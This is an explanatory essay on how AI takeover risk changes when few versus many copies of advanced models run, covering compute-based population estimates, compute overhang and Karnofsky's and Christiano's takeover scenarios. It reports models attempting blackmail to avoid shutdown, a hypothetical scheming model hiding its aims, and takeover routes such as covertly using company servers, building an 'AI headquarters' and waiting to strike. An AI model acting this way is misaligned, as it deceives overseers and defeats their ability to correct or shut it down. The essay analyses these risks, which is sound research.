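# AI risk when only a few advanced systems are built: threats, defences and timing

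## What counts as few systems: models, copies and developers

AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over human affairs that people cannot win back. Arguments that it could happen often depend on there being many copies of a system. A company that has trained one capable system can run it many times over, and hundreds of thousands of tireless copies that share information instantly might be a match for human institutions even if no single copy were cleverer than a gifted person. It is less clear how these arguments apply if the world develops AI slowly and runs only a few advanced systems. Some dangers should shrink, others should stay the same, and a hostile system might choose a different time to act. Most published work deals with large numbers of systems, so much of what can be said about small numbers is inferred from replies to that work, formal models and the events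 of 2026.

### Basic terms

A modern AI system is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a developer (a company or state that builds advanced AI) adjusts the weights until the system behaves roughly as intended. Each trained set of weights is a model. A model acts only when computers load its weights and run them on some input, and each running instance is a copy. A model can have one copy, millions, or none. The population is the number of copies running at the same time, and it is limited mainly by inference compute, the computing power used to run models rather than train them. Developers increasingly give copies tools and let them work through long tasks alone, and people usually call a copy working this way an agent.

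Training shapes a model's aims only indirectly. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a study of how law should deal with AI agents, compares training to scolding a puppy whenever it urinates indoors. The puppy may learn not to urinate anywhere indoors, or it may learn only to avoid the living room, and the owner finds out which when the puppy gets into another room. A model that pursues aims its developers did not intend is misaligned. The paper also cites experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, although nobody had asked them to.

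Scheming is a form of misalignment in which a system hides its unintended aims to gain power later. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an older and much-discussed account, describes a hypothetical model named Alex that understands how its own training works. While humans are in control, Alex can best earn a high reward by always looking safe. Good behaviour in testing would then be weak evidence of good aims. Many misaligned systems would not scheme, because they would lack the foresight or would misbehave openly. An AI that breaks out of its data centre has not taken over if its developer finds it and shuts it down a week later.

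### Few of what?

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, with multipolar outcomes in which several powers compete. Kaj Sotala's 2016 blog post *AI risk model* considered whether to expect a single AI or multiple AIs. Sotala wrote that few systems would be favoured by a breakthrough that rivals take years to rediscover, hardware that only a handful of organisations can afford, or regulation that admits only authorised groups, while a long period of open competition would favour many. Sotala also distinguished AIs with a shared goal, most likely made by one developer, from AIs with conflicting goals. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) placed an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing AIs between the singleton and a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many.

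These schemes count something like centres of power, without specifying how much AI activity is behind each one. A singleton could be one process in one building or a million copies spread across a continent. The same ambiguity appears in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours by Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each with one to three of its smartest AIs "in a million copies", and concluded that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. That scenario has few developers and few models, but millions of copies.

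The numbers of developers, models and copies matter for different reasons. Few developers means few organisations whose poor security, bad judgement or mistakes could cause a disaster, and few for a regulator to oversee. Few models means few separate results of training, so few different sets of aims that might have gone wrong. Few copies means little AI labour and little simultaneous activity to monitor. A small number of one doesn't guarantee a small number of another. One developer could train twenty models and run each of them once, or twenty companies could run the same model. If the developer has published that model's weights, it may not know who those companies are. Today there are usually few leading developers, a modest number of models and a very large number of copies, because training a frontier model costs vastly more than running one more copy of it.

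### Slow in what?

"Slow AI development" can also mean several things. Abilities can grow slowly, with each new model only a little better than the last. Developers can release models slowly, keeping a finished model in-house for months. Or the number of copies can grow slowly, however capable the models are.

A count of released models can miss a large number of running agents, as an episode from September 2026 shows. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics, had been solved, and it set an internal model to work on the rest. The group of agents that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had on the order of 10,000 members running at once and communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the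 cost in the millions of dollars. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, about a week after hearing the rumours, and had not released the model.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that same month that developers should pace the growth of AI capabilities. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, propose that developers also pace the number of agents, which they call population pacing. Developers would add agents step by step in controlled surroundings and measure how much more the group can do at each step. They base this on a mathematical model in which cooperating agents can spread uncontrollably once there are enough of them, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. They acknowledge that this is a toy model, and it does not establish that current populations are anywhere near such a threshold. But they do identify a real gap between the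 number of agents tested and the number used, which pacing capabilities would not close. OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents, while it ran 10,000 on Navier–Stokes.

### Some hard cases

Suppose one model runs as 200,000 copies. This is one system if we count models and 200,000 if we count copies. The copies amount to a workforce the size of a city, so the arguments about scale and speed in the takeover literature apply in full. They also share the same weights, so any flaw that training left in the weights is in every copy.

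Ten models with one copy each are nearly the reverse of one model with 200,000 copies. The ten training runs may have produced ten different sets of unintended aims, but there are only about as many workers as in a small office. This world has ten times as many models as the other and 20,000 times fewer running copies.

A controller with sub-agents is harder to count. Crawley and Tanaka count "units", which they define as active systems with their own model, tools, memory and resource budget that can help bring further units into the population. Copying weights to another machine adds no unit until something runs there that can join in the next attempt to expand. By the same logic, a controller and its internal sub-agents are one unit when they act as one system. This definition suits a theory of growth but is a poor measure of labour. It follows the practice of botnet researchers, who distinguish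 a compromised machine from one that has connected to the botnet's infrastructure. Arbel and colleagues open with a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, and they ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. It may well be one unit, but all eighteen copies use the data centre's electricity. It is safer to count every running copy, including sub-agents, and to note where it matters that a group of them works as one.

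Now suppose that governments slow the training of new models almost to a halt while businesses go on installing last year's model in every bank, warehouse and phone. Ability is flat and nothing new comes out, and yet the population could grow a hundredfold. Many people would call this slow AI. It is slow only in the growth of ability and in release, and it is a large-population world. (It does have one advantage over a world with the same population and newer models, which is that people have had longer to study the model in question.)

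The last case is one system that uses a whole data centre to work on a single problem. The Navier–Stokes effort came close, with one developer, one model, one question and some 10,000 copies. But OpenAI could in principle have used the same chips, at the same cost, to run far fewer copies that each reasoned for much longer. Crawley and Tanaka found that OpenAI's own data don't separate the number of copies from the computing power each one uses. The company reported that success on a set of mathematics problems rose roughly with the logarithm of computing power, without stating whether the extra power went into more agents, more thinking by each agent, or both.

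*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) distinguishes the number of AI individuals from the amount of cognitive work done, measured in basic computations across all the relevant systems. The second measure avoids the puzzles about how to count clones and forks, but it requires some idea of what the totals mean and a good estimate of how heavily the hardware is used. It is too coarse to settle questions about takeover on its own, since the same total could support ten thousand ordinary researchers or one extraordinary one. It does reveal a loophole in rules that limit copies but not computing power, because a developer could put all its computing power into the copies that remain.

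### Why counting AIs is disputed

A running copy is most sensibly defined as the model working through one conversation or task, on whatever hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the virtual instance. A copy cannot be identified with a particular machine, because data centres can send successive turns of one conversation to machines in different states, and one chip can serve many conversations at once.

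Philosophers debate more actively the separate question of whether the virtual instance is also the individual, the thing that has the aims. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that a user talks to a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation thread. Beckmann and Butlin explain that Chalmers rejects the model for that role because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. They also report the philosopher Jonathan Birch's more radical view that nothing persists through a conversation, because successive steps share little beyond the transcript and the weights. They reply that much more than the transcript passes between steps. For example, when Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, predicts the 101st word-piece of a text, it draws on 64,000 separate streams of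 information from the earlier positions. They consider the virtual instance a strong candidate for the individual, along with two candidates based on the persona, the character that a model adopts.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that one way of counting AI systems will suit every purpose. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) starts with Pando, a grove in Utah of around 47,000 genetically identical aspens on a single root system, which can be counted as one organism or 47,000, depending on why one asks. With AI, the individual might be the conversation, the weights, the model family, the character, or even all of today's similarly trained systems. The answer matters for safety plans that have AIs compete with or check one another, because these plans assume that the AIs are distinct. If they are not, Kulveit suggests, real competition may be hard to produce, as it is when one's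 right hand fences against one's left.

For practical purposes, Arbel and colleagues would count AI agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna deters nobody, and the law must treat them as two people. If each is content as long as either gets her way, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law must treat them as one. By this test, 200,000 copies of a model are a single agent if they want the same outcome and don't care which copy brings it about. They are 200,000 agents if each copy wants to be the one that completes its own task. Nobody can yet tell which is the case by looking inside a model, and behaviour can mislead because two copies may act alike while pursuing different goals.

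Training may also change the answer. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models on 1,200 short exchanges that stated what "I" refers to. Depending on the version, this was the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The exchanges contained no wishes or intentions. The versions that identified with their weights rejected a plan to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. When asked whether an identical deployment elsewhere was themselves, the original models agreed less than 1% of the time, the weights versions 70% of the time and the process versions never. The weights versions also approved their own shutdown 74% of the time when an identical deployment would take over the work, and 18% of the time when an unrelated system would. The models were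 choosing among labelled options in written scenarios, without real stakes. But the results suggest that a developer could change how many selves a population of copies contains, from the copies' own point of view, without starting or stopping any of them.

### Few against many, with ability held fixed

Few and many systems can be compared without settling any of this, as long as the comparison counts things an engineer could count. From here on, the small-number case is a world in which a few developers run a few models as dozens of copies in total, including sub-agents. In the large-number case, the same developers run the same models as hundreds of thousands of copies or more. Whether the copies in either case amount to one agent or many is a separate question that needs its own evidence each time it comes up.

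Unless stated otherwise, each copy has equal ability in the two worlds. Equal ability must include the computing budget and tools as well as the weights, for the reason given in the data-centre case. Crawley and Tanaka hold the same things constant when they compare populations of different sizes. The assumption is artificial. In a world that did go slowly, the few systems running in a given year would probably be weaker than those in a faster world, or they might be stronger if developers with idle chips let each copy think for much longer. Either difference would change the danger for reasons unrelated to the number of copies running.

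## How many copies a developer could run

A single division gives the number of copies that a set of chips can run:

population = available inference compute ÷ compute per copy

The number of copies a developer could run is the computing power it can devote to running the model divided by the computing power each copy needs, both measured in operations (single additions or multiplications) per second. Suppose a developer can devote 10²¹ operations per second to running a model. If each copy needs 10¹⁵, the developer can run a million copies. If each copy needs 10¹⁸, because it uses a thousand times more computing to do the same job, the developer can run a thousand. The copies in the two cases might be equally good at their work.

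A budget of 10²¹ operations a second is realistic for a large AI company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts chips in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, so the developer in the example needs about half a million H100s. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

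In practice, developers can run fewer copies than the formula gives. Chips rarely reach the speed on their data sheets, because a chip producing text spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. Developers also want their chips for training, experiments and serving customers, so the number of chips counted as available depends on their priorities.

### Past estimates

Holden Karnofsky made one of the best-known estimates in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argued that AIs no cleverer than people could still be a threat if there were enough of them. Starting from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that the first AI able to do whatever a remote worker can do would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The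 computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky concluded that the developer could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The total of 300 million copy-years measures work, and the number of copies running at once depends on how fast the developer's chips can do that work. A developer that took a year to train the model could run about 300 million copies at once on the same chips. One that trained it in 100 days must have more chips, and could run over a billion. The total also depends on how much computation each copy needs. Karnofsky assumes 10¹⁴ operations per second, a tenth of the central figure in Cotra's report. Using Cotra's figure would cut the total to 30 million copy-years, although Karnofsky notes that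 the report's central assumptions taken together would give a higher number.

*Counting AGIs* (Stewart Hunter and Taylor, 2024), a project for a course on AI governance, estimates the number of copies in several ways. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can do. Stewart Hunter and Taylor focus on an "AI coldsnap", in which AI reaches roughly human level and then stops improving for some years. A technical plateau, a government pause, or a war that cut off the supply of chips might cause one. The effect of AI on society during a coldsnap would depend largely on how many copies people could run. A coldsnap is slow AI development in one sense, but Stewart Hunter and Taylor mostly expected a great many copies to be running during it.

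They worked out the available compute from the size of the training run. A company that spends 2 × 10²⁹ operations on training over 100 days must have chips that can perform about 2.3 × 10²² a second. Where their methods differ is mainly in the cost of a copy:

- One method keeps the cost of producing a token (a word-piece, about three-quarters of a word) in fixed proportion to the cost of training, as it was for GPT-3. A larger training run then implies more chips but also dearer copies, and the two cancel out. With GPT-3's ratio the population comes to about 10,000 copies producing ten tokens a second each, whatever the size of the run. Stewart Hunter and Taylor found this their least appealing method.
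- Another assumes that running costs stay flat as models improve. They estimated that OpenAI was producing some 9 million tokens a second in 2024, enough for 900,000 copies at ten tokens a second. A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would raise that to 9 billion.
- A third takes the human brain as the yardstick, at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The company with 2.3 × 10²² could run 23 million copies.
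- The last counts chips. They took a forecast that a leading company might have the equivalent of 102 million H100s in 2030, and guessed that each could produce 2.56 tokens a second from a model 100 times larger than GPT-4. At ten tokens a second per copy, that makes 26 million.

One analysis concluded that the first population of copies could probably do the work of between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human professionals. The average of all its estimates was 2.8 billion, but dropping the ten highest and ten lowest reduced this to 61 million. Assuming that a model might need up to a thousand times as many tokens as a person for the same task lowered most of the estimates to tens or hundreds of thousands.

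*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gives a lower number. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. The scenario equates them to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Its authors have since moved back their median date for an AI coder of that standard by a year and a half.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which contains the calculations behind the scenario, estimates that the company would run about 300,000 copies in early 2027. Although the scenario is about a headlong race, Dean had the company spend only 6% of its compute on them. Dean did not expect that share to rise as the copies improved, because by then the company would have plenty of AI researchers and not enough chips for their experiments. If it had used all its compute with the same efficiency, it could have run about 5 million copies.

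Dean also calculated how a developer could trade copies for speed. On 1,000 specialised chips, it could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each fast copy runs 30 times faster, but the group produces about a fifteenth as much text, because spreading one copy over several chips uses the hardware less efficiently. A developer might still accept that loss to make a few copies fast.

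All these are forecasts, and the larger ones assume that running a copy takes very little compute compared with training the model. The view still has prominent supporters, including Amodei, who expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it on clusters of the size projected for about 2027, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

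### When each copy is expensive

While developers improved their models mainly through bigger training runs, it was natural to assume that each copy would need little computing power to run. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and showed that it scored better on hard mathematics when it had more computing power to think with. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford worked out how this affects the number of copies a developer could run. If a model needs 100 times more computing power for inference to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. On its first day, the model could therefore take on only 1% as many tasks as an equally able model that did not need the extra thinking. The developer could instead run the same number of copies 100 times more slowly,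 but would get no more work done in a day.

Each tenfold increase in inference can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use. Ord therefore suggested that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than people cost to employ. For a time, safety researchers could then study these systems while few businesses found them worth using. Under estimates like Karnofsky's, this period would not occur, because copies would be cheap and plentiful as soon as training ended.

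Developers don't have to give every copy extra compute for thinking. Ord points out that a developer might use 1,000 times more compute on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question. So compute per copy can vary widely, and the same chips might run a great many copies that use little compute alongside a handful that use far more. The number of high-compute copies may be more useful for judging risk than the total.

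Copies may not stay expensive for long, because a developer can use a slow, costly system to train a cheaper one that gives the same answers directly, a process called distillation. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network chose moves with the help of a search that consulted the network thousands of times, and DeepMind repeatedly trained the network to predict what the search would choose. The network alone eventually reached a professional-level rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 when it used the search, so distillation captured much, but far from all, of the benefit of thinking at length. Ord was unsure whether repeated distillation would work as well for language models, and as of October 2025 had not seen a laboratory succeed with it. Dean, by contrast, assumed large gains of this kind, with the leading company's best model shrinking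 to a fifth of its size during 2027 while becoming far more capable.

Ord's argument depends on developers getting most of their progress from extra inference while the underlying models improve slowly. Some evidence from 2026 is relevant to whether this condition holds.

OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes equations gives a rough idea of what it costs to run a copy of a frontier model. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents used about 130 billion output tokens and reached their proof after 88 hours. Spread evenly over 10,000 agents, that is about 40 tokens a second each. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes part cost about $6.5 million, or a little over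 $7 an hour per agent, which fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives gave.

That figure could be quite inaccurate. The internal model was significantly more capable than Astra and may have been more expensive to run, while public prices may include a profit. The estimate also leaves out the cost of everything the agents read, and some of the 10,000 agents may have joined late. But even if the true cost was five times higher, each agent would still have been much cheaper than a professional mathematician.

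So a single copy of a leading model did not turn out to be expensive in the way Ord thought possible, but the result was expensive because OpenAI ran thousands of copies for most of four days to get it. Running many copies in parallel is a way of using more inference on one problem.

OpenAI probably could have run many more copies. Even if each agent had needed ten H100s, a made-up figure that is probably too high, the group would have used 100,000 chips, or about 6% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had eight months earlier. Some hard problems also needed fewer agents. OpenAI reports that nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. At the same hourly rate, that would have cost less than $40,000.

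These agents were doing mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so their cost per hour is a poor guide to what it takes to replace a person in most jobs. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates how many people's output OpenAI could match by comparing the tokens it could produce in a day with those a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. The estimate is about 7 million "digital workers", or tens of millions in the piece's summary, but only for the narrow range of tasks that AI could do at the time. A digital worker here is a quantity of output, so far fewer than 7 million copies could produce that much if each one works quickly.

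### One company's chips or the world's

Most of these estimates count only the computing power a single developer has. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to this when *Counting AGIs* appeared. He argued that a company whose AI can do any remote job would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid almost anyone else for computing power, and would keep renting until its copies filled most of the world's data centres. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would end up running AGIs whichever of them won. The same would happen if somebody stole or published the weights, if rivals reinvented the method, or if an AI escaped and spread by itself. Byrnes preferred to divide all the computing power in the world by the amount each copy needs, for which he favoured a low figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second.

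Stewart Hunter and Taylor replied that the time before this happened might be substantial. They expected only a few companies to be near the frontier, so counting rivals would multiply the population by two or three. A barely general AI would be less likely to escape than a far more capable one. Much of the world's computing power would also be committed under long contracts, and they were not sure how quickly a developer could get more. They also pointed to things that might slow AI progress during a coldsnap, such as a plateau or a pause.

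Byrnes answered that this last group of reasons is mostly beside the point. They explain why a better model might be slow to arrive, but they do not stop people from running the existing model on the existing chips. This seems right, and it is why a halt in training need not keep numbers small. (A pause could be different if governments wrote it to cover the running of models as well as their training.)

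The contracts are a better reason to expect a delay, and figures for who has the chips give it some support. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. A developer that wanted to fill most of the world's chips would have to strike deals with these five, and Google and Meta build advanced models of their own. That might take months or years. But the owners would want to make the deals if the price was good enough, and Google could fill its own data centres without a deal.

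The table applies the formula to three stocks of chips to show how much the choice of stock matters. Every entry is a maximum because it uses the H100's rated speed.

| Chips running copies | 10¹⁴ operations a second per copy | 10¹⁵ per copy | 10¹⁸ per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example (0.5 million H100s) | 10 million | 1 million | 1,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 (1.7 million) | 34 million | 3.4 million | 3,400 |
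| The whole world (17.1 million) | 340 million | 34 million | 34,000 |

Using all the world's chips instead of only OpenAI's would multiply the number of copies by ten, while going from the lowest to the highest estimate of the compute each copy needs would divide it by 10,000. Byrnes and the two authors were arguing about the number of chips, which is the smaller of the two uncertainties. If copies need little compute, one developer can run millions of them on the chips it already has. If each copy needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, all the chips in the world could run only about as many copies as there are people in a small town.

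### Compute overhang

Any of these populations could be much larger than the one actually running. A compute overhang exists when there are already enough chips to run many more copies than are running now. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* takes the usual definition from the research group AI Impacts, which applies the term when a new kind of AI first appears and there is already enough hardware to run many copies of it.

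That post, by a writer using the name devrandom, shows why some overhang is nearly automatic. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second from a model of that size. If a copy needs 40 tokens a second, about the rate of OpenAI's mathematicians, one chip can serve 50 copies and the training cluster can serve 1.2 million. All the copies could start as soon as training finished. The post assumes that the same ratios would hold for an AGI, but notes that if the first AGI is a group of weaker models working together, each AGI will need more hardware and the overhang will be smaller. OpenAI's 10,000 agents were a step towards such a system.

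Slow development can make the overhang larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Suppose a cautious developer has the half-million H100s of the worked example and a model that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second per copy. It could run a million copies but runs only 50. If its fleet then grows at the world's rate for three years while the model stays the same, it could run 36 million, though anyone monitoring only the running copies would still see 50.

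Stopping training could have the same effect immediately. Stewart Hunter and Taylor drew on an Epoch AI finding that developers do best to divide their computing power about equally between training models and running them. A developer that stopped training could use the other half to run twice as many copies. So a pause that covers only training frees up chips to run more copies of existing models.

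The number of copies can also rise suddenly if each copy comes to need less computation. The developer in the worked example whose copies each need 10¹⁸ operations a second can run 1,000 of them and has no overhang, since every available chip is busy. If its engineers distil the model into one that does the same work with 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same chips can run 100,000 copies. This would take no new hardware and perhaps only a few weeks of work. A population limited by computation therefore stays small until somebody finds a more efficient way to run the model, while a developer that has chosen to run few copies can run more as soon as it changes its mind.

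"Overnight" is usually a slight exaggeration, because the chips in an overhang are seldom idle and have to be taken off other work first. This can be quick inside one company. OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August 2026 and set the first agents to work on 1 September. It then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes. By 5 September, eight days after training began and while the model was still in training, a group of about 10,000 copies had finished the proof. Moving chips between companies would take longer, for the reasons Stewart Hunter and Taylor gave.

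Karnofsky considered what would happen if people deliberately limited human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computing power. The rest of the world's chips would be "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase Karnofsky borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman. Anyone able to buy or rent enough of them could turn one copy into many, and so might an AI that gained access to them without permission.

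## Which dangers depend on numbers and which do not

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies was one step in his argument that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument describes the clearest case of a danger that depends on numbers. Other dangers depend on what a single copy can do, or on the job somebody has given it, and could be nearly as bad with fifty copies as with fifty million.

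### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky left aside why AIs would turn against people and asked only whether they would win if they did. The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever trains the first human-level model can run an enormous number of copies of it.
2. The copies share an aim that conflicts with human control, and they cooperate.
3. They can get money, property and servers that people cannot switch off.
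4. People notice too late to stop them.

Several hundred million copies of an AI system would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than a thousand to one, and the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one. The copies could also increase their numbers by doing skilled work to earn money for renting more chips, and by researching how to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

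Karnofsky assumed the second premise for the sake of argument. When a reader asked why AIs would cooperate, he replied that there was no clear answer, but that AIs trained in very similar ways would probably be more like each other than like people.

The third premise needs the most explaining, because people own the data centres and could unplug them. Karnofsky's answer was an "AI headquarters", a site where AIs could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. Human allies might rent the site for them in return for money or a promise of good treatment later. Copies inside a company might instead exploit holes in its security to use its servers for themselves while appearing to work on its products. AIs that already ran military drones might defend a piece of territory. Once a headquarters had enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many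 small countries. They could switch off the AIs they still controlled, but would then lose the servers and robots that those AIs operated.

Karnofsky supported the last premise with an analogy to civil wars. People who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they have a real chance. Misaligned AIs might do the same, with a few failures that alarm people but don't persuade them to give up AI. A reader objected that humans could also start fighting quickly, and that nearly all of them would be on the same side, which is rarely true in a civil war. The reader conceded that humanity has an uneven record of uniting against global problems.

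### The same argument with fifty copies

The first premise fails if a developer runs only fifty copies of a human-level model. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as about 210 office workers. If they also thought 30 times faster than people, they would match a workforce of about 6,300. That could be a formidable company, but it would be far too small to rival human civilisation.

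The third premise becomes much weaker. Several of the routes to a headquarters depend on people having already put AIs in charge of companies, robots and weapons, and fifty copies cannot be in charge of much. People could also switch them off without losing much, since only a few research projects would be delayed. By contrast, on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". In that world, people would have no other way of getting the work done, the AIs could stop anyone who tried to reverse the arrangement, and nearly everyone doing anything would be an AI that opposed reversing it.

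Having only a few copies does little to weaken the second premise, because fifty copies of one model are about as likely to share an aim as fifty million.

The fourth premise is harder to judge. People could read much of what fifty copies do, so they should catch a plot more easily, but they would also get fewer warnings. If each copy had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of misbehaving openly, 100,000 copies would produce about a hundred incidents a year, while fifty copies would produce about one every twenty years. A developer that saw no incidents for a decade might conclude that its model was safe, though it had run too few copies to find out.

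Karnofsky thought that a world with only a few advanced AI systems might even be more dangerous in some ways, because an AI that escaped would face little competition for server space. That depends on whether a few systems could make many copies of themselves.

A self-described non-specialist who criticises Karnofsky's scenario doubts that a developer could quickly find useful work for hundreds of millions of copies, even if it could run them in 2036. A manager who suddenly had a million new staff would need job descriptions, a hierarchy and some way to stop them getting in one another's way. Turning research into products also takes physical prototypes, factories, trials and regulators' approval, and the first developer might have only six months to two years before rivals caught up.

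OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem has weakened the point about management, at least for work a computer can check. The point about factories and trials still seems right.

The critic also thought Karnofsky had left out governments. At 2021 prices, the scenario's training run would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output, so states would probably pay for some of it and treat the result as a weapon. They might build guarded research sites with their own power supply, hardened against missiles and staffed by people who distrust outsiders. Such a site would make an excellent AI headquarters, and the AIs would not have to trick anyone into building it. The critic therefore concluded that takeover was plausible and did not depend much on having hundreds of millions of copies. If that is right, a few copies in a well-protected site could be more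 worrying than a larger number in ordinary offices.

### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without any attack. Christiano described how in *What failure looks like* (2019), which has two parts.

In the first part, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, while progress on goals they cannot measure falls behind. For example, an AI can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime. Society can correct its measures for a while, but the corrections eventually become too complicated for people to make without AIs, which people again judge by what they can measure. Companies end up making profits by manipulating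 their customers, and police forces keep complaints low by suppressing them. People may really be getting richer in the meantime, so there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In the second part, some AIs seek influence for its own sake. Training would favour them, since behaving well is a good way to gain influence. They would remain useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, with each failing system pushing others into unfamiliar situations.

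Both parts require people to use AI widely. Christiano wrote that the post describes "reasonably broad deployment", and that faster progress would make the same basic problems more likely to occur inside a single AI lab. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he agreed with an audience member that people are more likely to understand AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each. When AIs are everywhere, people don't have time to look at how each decision was reached, so they train AIs on results, and other AIs do most of the monitoring. Christiano thought it was possible for a lone AI to scheme against a world of humans, but that catastrophe was more likely to come from a world in which very few people understood the most important activities.

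The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists have long studied cases where someone (the principal) hires an agent who knows more and has different interests. The agent can usually extract something extra, called an agency rent. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting that more capable AIs would extract so much rent that people would end up far worse off. The economic models don't predict this. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a kingdom, and argued that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing cleverer ones.

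In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the example of Edward V of England, who became king at twelve in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne, and Edward disappeared. The economic models assume that courts and contracts keep working, but Edward's did not. The example is also relevant to small numbers of AI systems, because one man in the right office, with some allies, deposed Edward, and a larger household of ordinary servants would have posed less of a threat.

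Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, asked Christiano whether the scenario needs extremely high agency rents. Christiano said it does not. He argued that rents make AIs richer as a group, which gives people a powerful competitor they did not have before. People might be better off in absolute terms and still lose most of their say over the future, or lose a conflict with that competitor. Hanson and Christiano were therefore partly arguing about different things, since Hanson's models are about whether hiring an agent pays, while Christiano was worried about who holds power after everyone has hired one.

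*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if no AI ever set out to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, institutions no longer need people and have less reason to respect their votes and choices. Losing influence in one area can also lead to losing it in another, for instance when companies that employ few people use their profits to lobby for rules that favour automation.

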